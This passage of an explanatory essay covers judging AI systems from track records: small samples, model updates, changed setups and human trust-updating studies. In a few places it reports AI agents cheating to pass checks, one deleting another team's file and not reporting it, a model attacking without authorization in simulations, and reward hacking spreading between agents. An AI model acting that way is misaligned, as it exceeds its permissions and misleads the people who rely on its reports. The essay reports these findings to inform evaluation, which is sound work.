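A smaller advantage takes even longer to establish. Showing that self-driving cars have 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, instead of 20% fewer, would take 215 billion miles. The calculation also assumes that the human death rate is fixed and known, but it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so the cars would have to beat a different rate by the time the test ended.

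One way around the problem is to count milder failures, which happen more often. A few million miles can be enough to learn something about crashes. What crashes reveal about deaths depends on whether the two are related in the same way for machines as for people. A self-driving car might avoid most minor bumps and still, very occasionally, fail to recognize a pedestrian. An early comparison that Kalra and Paddock cite suggested that Google's cars had fewer crashes with only property damage, but it did not support conclusions about injuries or deaths.

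Kalra and Paddock recommend adding other evidence, such as simulations and tests of particular scenarios, though they expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars go on sale. In the clerk's calculation, a reader with this evidence starts from a stronger belief and so needs fewer miles. But the simulations have to be realistic, and nobody can fully check that without driving.

For some errors, then, most of the record can only come from real use. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the dilemma this creates. Allowing the cars on the road might help them match the average human driver sooner, and so save more lives overall, but a backlash after an early crash could stop the industry. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies and rules that regulators revise on a schedule as results come in, which resembles loosening the review of an AI system in stages.

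### Splitting a record by type of case

An overall accuracy figure hides differences between types of case. Separate records for each type can show those differences, but each record is much smaller. If the clerk's 200 invoices come in ten formats, with 20 of each, the interval for a format with 16 right answers is again 58% to 92%. For a format with ten right answers, it is about 30% to 70%.

Splitting a record by format also produces false alarms. Suppose the system gets 80% of invoices right in the long run in each of ten formats. In a record with 20 invoices per format, there is about a 60% chance that at least one format will have 13 or fewer right answers, which is 65% or less. A clerk who picks out the worst format and stops trusting the system there may be reacting only to chance.

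A better method is to use the overall record as the starting belief for each format. Say the clerk counts the overall 80% as ten cases, eight of them right. A format with ten right answers out of 20 then gets an estimate of (8 + 10) / (10 + 20), or 60%, instead of 50%. The right weight depends on how much true accuracy varies between formats. If it varies a lot, the clerk should rely almost entirely on each format's own record.

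The same reasoning applies to entirely different tasks. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would reset their beliefs about an AI system when switching from, say, grammar checking to travel planning, because its accuracy may differ between them. A complete reset seems too strict. If systems that are good at one task tend to be good at the other, success at grammar checking is some evidence of skill at travel planning, though weaker evidence than a few scored itineraries.

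### When the system changes

So far, the problem has been too few cases. Collecting more takes time, and in that time the developer may replace the system.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public set of safety results that shows how much two models from one developer can differ. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one example from the test, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

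A track record applies to a particular model, not to everything its maker releases. Someone who had learned to trust "Google's AI" from using Neon would badly misjudge Flash. Those two models come from different generations, but models within Gemini 4 also differ widely. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon.

A model's maker is still some evidence of how far to trust it. Faisal notes that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. It would therefore be reasonable to start with a better opinion of a new model from either company than of one from a random developer, but that opinion should be weak enough for a modest number of real cases to overturn.

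The test has only 25 scenarios, so small differences between models mean little. OpenAI's two newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in 0.8% and 1.1% of runs, which is too small a difference to justify choosing one over the other. Repeating a scenario improves the estimate for that scenario but reveals little about how the model would act in others. The small number of scenarios can't explain the gap between 8.0% and 62.8%, even if each scenario counts as a single case.

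A newer version can also behave worse than the one it replaces. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). An overseer who relied on the older models' record would have underestimated how often Astra would attack without authorization.

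Successive versions of a system usually have a lot in common, so it is sensible to keep the old record after an update but give it less weight. Suppose the old version of the invoice system was right in 160 cases out of 200, and the clerk counts this as only 20 cases when judging the new version. If the new version then gets 12 right out of 20, the estimate is (16 + 12) / (20 + 20), or 70%. Keeping the old record at full weight would give 78%, and discarding it would give 60%. How much weight to keep is a matter of judgment, but the effects of earlier updates are a useful guide.

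### Better on average, worse for the user

An update that makes a system more accurate can still make its users' decisions worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) imagines a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the predictions for those patients.

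They tested the idea with an online game. Paid participants decided whether 150 objects were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. The objects' true labels were random, so participants could not learn to do the task themselves, only which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as all blue squares. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Participants could also choose to have the answer worked out reliably, with no net gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so someone who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average, while someone who knew exactly when to reject it would earn 3.2 cents per object.

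Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some participants the update only removed errors, so that Marvin now failed on small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and they did better than people who kept the old version. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. These participants did worse than people who kept the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

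Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining introduces new errors. They trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, then calculated a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also got right. The models predicted whether a convict would reoffend, whether a hospital patient would die and whether a borrower would default. The new model performed better overall every time, but the compatibility score ranged from 40% to 76%.

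These low scores probably overstate the danger for better systems. A model trained on 200 examples is weak, which leaves a lot of room for new errors. When accuracy goes from 95% to 98%, as in the doctor's case, the new version can be wrong on at most about 2% of the cases that the old one got right. Those few errors are still dangerous because the doctor no longer checks those cases.

Developers can reduce the problem by training a new model with an extra penalty for errors that the old one did not make. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty made updates more compatible and reduced performance only slightly, while a large one reduced it more. Without such a penalty, an updated record should include both the new accuracy figure and the kinds of case that have got worse, because users need to know both.

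### When the setup changes

A system can also change without getting a new version number. The company that runs it may alter its instructions, connect it to new sources of information or switch safeguards on or off. A record from one setup may not apply to another, even if the underlying model is the same.

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven AI services answered common questions from voters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in the October sample were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

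ChatGPT's one-in-ten figure may have gone out of date almost immediately. OpenAI announced in an October 20 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now uses registration deadlines and polling locations from Democracy Works, an organization that collects them with election officials. Depending on which days the October sample covers, the figure may mix answers from before and after that change.

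Testers sometimes deliberately use an unusual setup. AISI turned off GPT-6 Astra's safeguards against cyberattacks to see what the model would attempt without them. It did the same in a later test of whether models could break into a simulated company network, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. The test is therefore informative about the worst case but a poor guide to what an ordinary customer will experience.

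### When the cases change

A record can also become outdated even if the system doesn't change. The system described earlier is right on 95% of routine questions and 50% of unusual ones, which gives 80% overall when a third of its questions are unusual. If that share rises to half, its overall accuracy falls to about 73%, even though its accuracy on each type stays the same.

Researchers call this covariate shift, a change in the mix of cases that a system receives. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied people's reliance on machine-learning models under such a shift. A user with a separate record for each type of case can correct for the shift by recalculating the average with the new proportions, as in the example, but a user with only the overall 80% cannot. Separate records therefore remain useful despite their small samples, but they do not help with a type of case that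 has never come up before.

The right answer to a question about current events can change. An answer about a registration deadline can be right in September and wrong in October because the state extended the deadline. During the 2024 US presidential election, researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 language models and collected over 16 million responses. The models' answers also shifted noticeably with updates and campaign events (Zhao, 2025, *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election*).

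Users who keep scoring cases can detect a drop in accuracy, but it takes many cases. If a system falls from 90% accuracy to 80%, the expected number of errors in the next 20 cases rises from two to four. A system that is still 90% accurate will make four or more errors in 20 cases about 13% of the time, so four errors are only weak evidence of a drop. In 100 cases, the expected number rises from 10 to 20, and an unchanged system would almost never make that many. A team that scores ten cases a week would need ten weeks to score 100.

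Anyone using a track record has to choose how far back it should go. A short window quickly reflects changes in the system but gives a very uncertain estimate. Lengthening the window makes the estimate more precise, but it then describes how good the system used to be. If a system changes often and outcomes arrive slowly, a user may never have a record that is both precise and current.

### Good scores that do not carry over

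When testers already know the right answers, they can avoid much of this delay by running the same tests on every new version, as Gray Swan does. But a system that scores well in the test may not do as well in real work, where the circumstances may differ in ways the testers did not consider.

The presence of other AI agents is one such circumstance. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

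An excellent record from tests of single agents could therefore mislead anyone who planned to use the agents as a team. The effect also lasted beyond the original task. When agents moved to a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. An agent's record may depend on what it has recently seen, even when its model, setup and current task are the same.

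A score can also mislead if the model was trained on the test's questions, since it may then do well on them without behaving any better elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a developer can still train a model on similar ones.

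## How people revise their trust after each success or failure

Researchers can track changes in trust by asking people to rate it numerically after each answer an AI system gives. In these experiments, most people revise their trust in the right direction but by too little, and many ratings don't change at all. Yet one error usually lowers trust more than one success raises it, and well-known research holds that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make a mistake. These findings suggest that people react both too slowly and too quickly, which is hard to reconcile unless the studies measure different things.

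### Moving half as far as the evidence warrants

The most detailed measurements of slow updating come from Biswas and colleagues. They recruited 240 American adults online to work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten cases of each task. In each case, they either let the AI answer or answered alone, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next case right. The researchers scripted the AI to be right in 30% of grammar cases, 60% of travel cases and 90% of picture cases, and varied the order of the tasks.

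The more firmly a person holds a belief, the less one outcome should change it. To measure this firmness, the researchers asked people before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. Suppose someone starts at 70% and expects to say about 73% after a right answer and about 64% after a wrong one. This means their starting belief is as firm as one based on ten past cases, and the Bayesian formula then gives the ideal size of every later revision.

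On average, people moved 0.52 points for every point the formula called for. After a wrong first answer, the person in the example should drop by about 6 points but at this rate would drop by about 3. Psychologists have known about this tendency, which they call conservatism, since the 1960s.

The benchmark relies on people's forecasts of their own reactions, so it is set too high if they exaggerate when answering hypothetical questions. Many people also gave answers that made no sense, such as expecting to trust the AI more after an error. The figure of 0.52 uses fewer than half of the 720 sequences of ten cases. Looser inclusion rules, some of which substituted a standard strength of belief for unusable answers, gave 0.47 to 0.49.

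Although these beliefs changed slowly, they still affected whether people let the AI answer. Among people equally confident in their own ability, a belief in the AI that was 10 points higher raised the odds of letting it answer by about a fifth. Ten points more self-confidence lowered those odds by about a seventh when belief in the AI was equal.

### Most reports did not change

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026), a reanalysis by the same researchers, changes how the average should be read. It found that 67.3% of belief reports were exactly the same after an outcome as before it, and another 9% changed by less than 5 points. Across all reports in this version of the analysis, people moved 0.494 points for every point the formula called for, compared with 0.949 among the reports that changed.

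The researchers warn against concluding that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention, and there are good reasons to agree. Leaving out every unchanged report removes the clearest cases of underreaction, so the remaining reports are bound to look more responsive. Some of the changes may also be late. A person who ignores two errors and then lowers their report by 15 points after the third looks very responsive to the third, because the analysis compares the whole drop with the change that one error justified. An average near 1 can also combine people who react far too much with people who react too little.

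Someone who responds perfectly to one outcome in three and ignores the others would score 1 on the changed reports but use only a third of the evidence. Participants who changed their report at least once began each task an average of 30.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy and finished it 21.1 points away. If their starting beliefs carried as much weight as ten cases, updating ideally on every one of ten more cases would have halved the gap, to about 15 points.

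Participants who never changed a report were 29.5 points off at both the start and the end, so being right already doesn't explain why they made no changes. The AI's results also differed from their expectations about as much as from everyone else's.

However, people's beliefs may change even when their reports don't. A person may feel slightly more confident but not bother to move a slider by 2 points, or may round to the nearest ten. This explanation fits the finding that larger surprises were more likely to change a report. It also fits the timing, because people changed about 37% of their reports in the first three cases of a task and roughly 30% after that, and ideal revisions also get smaller as evidence accumulates. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that beliefs can seem to move in sudden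 steps because leaving an estimate alone takes less effort than changing it.

Some of the unchanged reports probably also come from people whose beliefs did not change. When Biswas and colleagues fitted 13 models to each sequence of ten reports, a model in which the belief never changes fitted best for 35.5% of them. It fitted best in all three tasks for 42 of the 240 people. These labels are rough, because in simulations the method correctly identified non-updaters only 60% of the time. Neither AI literacy nor general trust in automation predicted who would be labeled a non-updater.

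### Carrying an impression into the next task

People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues found that someone who ended a task with a belief 10 points higher began the next one 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model.

Part of the link may be due to optimism rather than experience, because people who are more optimistic about machines will give higher numbers both at the end of one task and at the start of the next. Before seeing any results, participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation expected the AI to be about 8 points more accurate.

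The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test, because chance decided whether the AI had done well or badly in a person's previous task. People whose previous task had a 90% accurate AI started the next one only about 5 points higher than people whose previous task had a 30% accurate AI. Slow updating helps to explain why the effect was so small, since people's beliefs never reflected much of the 60-point difference in accuracy.

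Carrying trust over from one task to another can still mislead users of a general-purpose assistant. Someone who has seen it fail at grammar will be slightly too suspicious of its answers about pictures, and someone who has just seen it do well on pictures will trust its grammar slightly too much.

### Why one failure outweighs one success

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how individual successes and failures change people's trust in an automated aid. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and later tested their memory with 40 pairs, each containing one picture from the earlier set. For each pair, participants made a first choice, saw the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether the final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on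 the group. The table shows the average change in trust after each combination of events, except for two combinations that almost never happened.

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
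| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When everything else was the same, wrong advice lowered trust in the aid roughly three times as much as right advice raised it. Lee and Moray saw the same pattern in 1992 in a simulated pasteurization plant, where trust rose gradually while a pump worked and fell sharply when it failed. The pump failed only twice in 50 trials, so each failure was a surprise. Yang and colleagues showed that failures still affect trust more than successes do when up to 12 of 40 recommendations are wrong.

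When successes are expected, a failure should lower trust more than a success raises it, as it did for the clerk with the invoices, though researchers often call this a negativity bias. For trust to settle at a steady level, each failure has to lower it about 2.3 times as much as a success raises it if the aid is 70% accurate, four times as much if it is 80% accurate and nine times as much if it is 90% accurate. A ratio of about 3 therefore doesn't show that people overreact to failure.

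After 40 pairs, average trust was 57 for the 70% accurate aid, 74 for the 80% accurate one and 82 for the 90% accurate one. People had learned to trust the more accurate aids more, although nobody had told them the accuracy figures. Trust ratings are not probabilities, so they can't show whether people trusted each aid exactly as much as they should have.

### Judging advice by how things turned out

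The last row of the table shows that the same mistake by the aid reduced trust more when participants followed it. When their first choice was right and the aid contradicted it, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched and got the pair wrong, but by only 3.7 if they kept their answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by how good it was at the time.

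Another possible explanation is that, because people chose whether to switch, those who kept their answer may already have suspected that the aid was wrong and so been less surprised by the error. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also found no clear effect of the final result when the advice was right. Whatever the cause, people tend to give harmless errors less weight than a record does if it counts every wrong output, including those that nobody followed.

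People also compared the aid with themselves. Right advice raised trust more when their own first choice had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2 points). Wrong advice lowered trust more when their first choice had been right, although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers call this a contrast effect and consider it irrational, but it may be partly sensible. A pair that the participant got wrong was probably harder than average, so getting it right is better evidence of the aid's ability. Advice is also more useful to someone who would otherwise have been wrong, and people rating their "trust" may partly be rating usefulness.

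### Following a system that gets better or worse

People have to notice when a system's accuracy changes. Strickland and colleagues reanalyzed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, with 240 students in the final data. The students classified ships with automated advice. After each ship, they learned whether the advice was right and estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be right. In the first experiment, the advice was 90% accurate for one group and 60% accurate for another over the first 40 ships. It was then 75% accurate for both groups over the next 80, and nobody told the students about the change.

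The students' estimates moved toward the true accuracy but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The most recent result also had a strong influence. A simple Bayesian calculation can't produce that, because it gives every past case the same weight. So Strickland and colleagues tested several other models of learning, including one known as the delta rule, in which a person closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the latest outcome:

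new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 100 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. If *a* is 0.05, a person at 75% goes up to 76.25% after a success and down to 71.25% after a failure. Older cases gradually lose their influence. The model that fitted best overall combines a slow-changing estimate of this kind with a fast-changing one. The person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when results become surprising enough, which is sensible if the system may have changed without notice. Individuals varied a lot in which model described them best.

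Other experiments have found that trust follows reliability poorly or not at all. In one by Rittenberg and colleagues, an aid's accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials or fell from 100% to 50%. Trust fell in both groups. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, ran a similar experiment in which 80 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. Trust stayed flat in both groups, but people tended to become more willing to switch to the aid's answer when the aid was improving and less willing when it was declining.

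In both experiments, nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so they could judge the aid mainly by how often it agreed with them. Someone who is right 70% of the time when working alone would agree with a useless aid in 50% of cases and with a perfect one in 70%. The perfect aid would still seem wrong in 30% of cases, which may be why participants' trust rose so little when the aid improved.

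People could also have switched to the aid's answer more often without noticing that the aid had improved. That same person is wrong in 30% of disagreements with the useless aid and in all disagreements with the perfect one. If people feel less sure when they are wrong, they will switch more often as the aid gets better, whatever they think of it.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the 300-trial design with another 80 people and gave them the right answer after every trial. They expected trust to follow the aid's accuracy, but it hardly changed. The group that started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than the group that started with an aid no better than chance, even in the last 50 trials, when the two aids' accuracy had reversed.

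The accuracy of people's final answers rose and fell with the accuracy of the aid. Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign that people kept relying on the aid out of complacency. That may be true, but anyone who accepts a fixed share of an aid's advice will do better when the aid improves, so final accuracy is weak evidence of whether people noticed the change.

This result is hard to reconcile with the ship experiments, where feedback clearly changed people's answers. Participants answered different questions, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The students estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be right, on the same screen that showed the latest result. Every ten trials, Holland and Neyedli's participants rated how much they agreed that they could trust the system. A general attitude may change more slowly than a specific estimate. Timing probably matters too,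 because Yang and colleagues also asked about trust in general, but they asked after every pair and saw it change each time.

### Losing trust after a visible error, and getting it back

The best-known reaction to errors is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in their 2015 paper *Algorithm aversion*. Biswas and colleagues summarize the finding as follows: a few visible errors can reduce trust by more than Bayesian updating would justify, and people then mistakenly rely less even on algorithms that are better than the alternative.

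Later work suggests that the damage can be repaired. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021), 201 people searched for housing in three sessions within a week. Each search offered 12 homes, only one of which met all the requirements, and participants earned a small bonus for finding it. They could look through the homes themselves or ask an AI system for a suggestion, which they could check before submitting. The system's advice was accurate in some sessions and inaccurate in others, depending on the group.

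First impressions strongly influenced trust, which rose and fell slowly. But when accurate sessions followed a faulty first one, trust recovered and even improved significantly. Yang and colleagues' averages also suggest that trust recovers fairly quickly, at least when little is at stake. If an error lowers trust by about 4 points and a success raises it by between 1 and 2, two to four successes make up for an error.

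Conditions in the housing study made it easier for people to regain trust in the system. Each session had only two searches, so a bad first session was short. Searching by hand was deliberately tedious, which gave people a reason to try the system again, and they could see for themselves whether a suggestion met the requirements. Someone who stops using a system after an error doesn't see its later answers, so they have no such chance to regain trust. Lee and See described this feedback loop, which could make the loss of trust permanent even for someone who would readily forgive an early failure.

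### Slow to learn, quick to give up

Slow updating and dramatic reactions to errors can both be real, partly because people start with different expectations of a system. Suppose two users each give a new system a 95% chance of getting its first answer right. One thinks the system is good but occasionally makes mistakes, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from 20 cases. After one error, this user should lower the estimate to about 90%. The other thinks there is a 90% chance that the system never makes mistakes and a 10% chance that it is faulty and right only half the time, which also works out to 95%. A single error rules out the first possibility, so this user should lower the estimate to 50%.

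Both users have reasoned perfectly. A user whose trust collapses after one error may therefore have expected perfection rather than misjudged the evidence. A researcher who knows only the starting figure of 95% can't tell whether either reaction was too strong.

The length of the record matters as well. When trust stands at 75%, the delta rule from the ship experiments, with *a* at 0.05, lowers it by 3.75 points after a wrong answer, however long the record is. The ideal drop shrinks as the record grows. If someone starts with a 75% estimate, held as firmly as if it came from ten cases, and the first answer is wrong, the ideal drop is about 6.8 points, so a person following the delta rule underreacts by almost half. After 200 cases that have left the estimate at 75%, the ideal drop is less than 0.4 points, so the delta rule's drop is ten times too large.

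This could explain much of the conflict. Biswas and colleagues observed only the first ten cases of each task, where a person with this habit would seem conservative. Later on, the habit would produce the strong influence of recent results seen in the ship experiments, which ran for up to 160 cases. Some of that later sensitivity is justified if the system might have changed.

A small change in belief can cause a large change in behavior. Suppose a user is right 74% of the time alone and believes that a system is right 76% of the time, so it makes sense to let the system answer. If the system then makes an error and the user revises this belief by only half the ideal amount, it falls to about 72.5%, and it now makes sense for the user to answer alone. An observer who sees only the choices will conclude that one mistake made the user stop trusting the system, while a researcher who asks for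 the user's estimates will record conservatism, meaning that the user revised too little.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that designers show users a running tally that includes the number of examples, such as eight of ten checked answers right in the current session. They did not test the idea. If people give the latest result the same weight whether it is the tenth or the two-hundredth, the number of examples may help them more than the percentage correct.

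## Accuracy figures and how they are presented

Users often see a track record as a single percentage, such as "90% accurate", rather than as a series of successes and failures. This figure influences how often people follow a system, but once they have seen a few results for themselves, they soon weigh those against it. A percentage leaves out much of what a user needs to know. Researchers have tried several ways to present accuracy better, and most changed people's opinion of the system more than their decisions.

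### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared the effects of stated accuracy, a figure from earlier tests, and observed accuracy, which users see on their own cases. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 people recruited online predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read about two people, predicted whether one would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer.

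The instructions gave the model's accuracy on a large set of earlier cases as 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or did not mention accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions, but this involved no deception because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that agreed on all 40 dates. After 20 dates, a screen showed participants their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

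Before that screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the others, while people who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read no accuracy figure. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. After the screen, it explained 1.4%. For how often people's final answers matched the model's, the figure fell from 3.6% to 0.7%, and for self-reported trust it fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. All these effects were statistically significant. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

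The differences between groups shrank less than the drop in explained variation suggests, because explained variation depends on the square of those differences. If people varied as much after the screen as before it, the differences shrank to 40–50% of their earlier size.

Even that may be too much. The stated figures came from 500 test cases, and the screen covered only 20 more. Pooling the two would put the "60%" model at 61% and the "90%" model at 90%, so the gap between them should hardly have changed. But participants knew only that the earlier data set was large, and pooling makes sense only if the new dates resemble the old ones. Yin and colleagues think it is probably good for people to rely on their own observations when real cases differ from test cases, but warn that a few early errors could make people distrust an accurate model.

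In the second experiment, with 757 people, the model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. This figure affected how often people followed the model after it had been right on all of the first 20 dates, but had no detectable effect after it had been right on only 11 of them. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, and this wider gap had an effect even when the observed accuracy was 55%. Observed accuracy also had its own effect in that experiment. Everyone saw identical predictions in the second half, but people who had seen the model do better in the first half followed it more.

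### Comparing the model's score with one's own

In the first experiment, every group followed the model more after seeing the screen showing its accuracy, including people who had expected 90% or 95% and saw 80%. If these people had mainly been comparing the result with the stated figure, they should have lost trust.

Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants matched or beat the model in the first half, so the screen gave nearly everyone a reason to follow it more. The most informative participants were the 146 who read that the model was 60% accurate and then scored between 60% and 80% themselves. They had beaten the model's stated accuracy but not its observed accuracy, and after the screen they switched to its answers 11 to 15 percentage points more often.

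The one exception was a model with a stated accuracy of 90% that turned out to be right 55% of the time. People who had scored below 55% did not clearly follow it more, perhaps because disappointment offset the effect of seeing that it had scored higher than they had. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and no group continued without seeing the screen, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the increase.

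### Accuracy and confidence together

Many systems also report a confidence score for each answer. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave 1,224 people the speed-dating task with both accuracy figures and confidence scores. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, its observed accuracy on the first 20 dates was 55% or 95%, and its confidence scores were either all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%. The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, of the higher value of each on the last 20 dates.

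| Measure | Higher confidence | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that the model's answers were right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Final answers that matched the model's | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switches to the model's answer | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on people's behavior, although it was based on only 20 cases. Higher stated accuracy made people switch more only when observed accuracy was also high.

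Confidence scores changed how much people believed the answers but did not clearly change whether they followed them. One explanation Rechkemmer and Yin offer is that people switch to the model's answer only once their belief in it passes some threshold. Someone who is right 55% of the time alone already has reason to follow an answer with a 60% chance of being right, so raising that chance to 67% doesn't change the decision. Another explanation is that people copied the score when they reported their belief, because both used the same scale from 0 to 1. The experiment compared a model whose confidence scores were generally high with one whose scores were generally low, so it does not show whether scores help people pick out a system's doubtful answers.

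### What one percentage hides

A screening tool can be 95% accurate without detecting any cases of a disease. If 5% of patients have the disease and the tool labels everyone healthy, then among 1,000 patients it is right about the 950 who are healthy and wrong about the 50 who are sick. A second tool that correctly identifies 80% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones would detect 40 of the 50 sick patients, but its overall accuracy would be lower, at 89.5%.

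| Among 1,000 patients, 50 of them sick | Always answers "healthy" | Second tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sick patients found | 0 | 40 |
| Sick patients missed | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89.5% |

The second tool is less accurate but usually much more useful. It has 40 fewer misses and 95 more false alarms than the first, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. An accuracy figure gives the two errors equal weight, although users generally do not consider them equally bad. In a survey by Kay and colleagues that Yin and colleagues describe, people judging hypothetical systems tended to care more about the share of real events a system caught than about the share of its alarms that were real. The size of that difference depended on what the system was for.

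The accuracy figure also doesn't show the base rate, which is how common the condition is. If only 1% of 1,000 patients are sick, the second tool finds eight of the ten sick patients and raises 99 false alarms. Its accuracy is still about 90%, but only 8 of its 107 alarms are real, or about 7%. When 5% of patients were sick, 40 of 135 alarms were real, or about 30%. A user who knows only the accuracy can't tell that an alarm is now much less likely to be real.

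The 1% example matches a textbook case about breast cancer screening that von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) recount in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. Many people, including physicians, assume that a positive result means an 80% chance of cancer, because the test finds 80% of cancers. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how common something is.

Their own experiment shows how a lopsided data set can inflate an accuracy figure. They built two models to diagnose colds, influenza or dengue fever from a patient's symptoms. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and was right about 82% of the time on new cases. The other was trained on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue. It was 95% accurate on that data, where always answering "dengue" would have scored about 90%, but only 73% accurate on a test set that did not overrepresent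 dengue.

The researchers then had 46 people diagnose 60 invented patients with advice from each model. They chose the cases so that each model's observed accuracy was exactly 50%, but people relied on the two models very differently. When people started out wrong and the advice was right, they switched to it 55% of the time with the balanced model and 12% of the time with the dengue-heavy one. When they started out right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% of the time with the dengue-heavy one.

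Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the dengue-heavy model's bias and stopped listening to it, even when it was right. That was partly reasonable, since the instructions had described dengue as very rare in Europe. But the bias also influenced them. They chose dengue more often after seeing the model's advice and, over time, before seeing it too. The sample was small, and few people would keep using a tool that is wrong half the time, so the effects may differ in size in real use. The comparison still shows that people can treat two equally accurate systems very differently because the systems make different kinds of errors.

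A percentage also doesn't show how many cases it is based on, as with the clerk's two 80% records, or how well the user would do without the system.

### Ways of presenting accuracy

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people make poor use of accuracy figures because they don't understand them. In the main study, 281 people decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice. A second also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the figure with an analogy, which compared the system's reliability to the accuracy of a five-day weather forecast, the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

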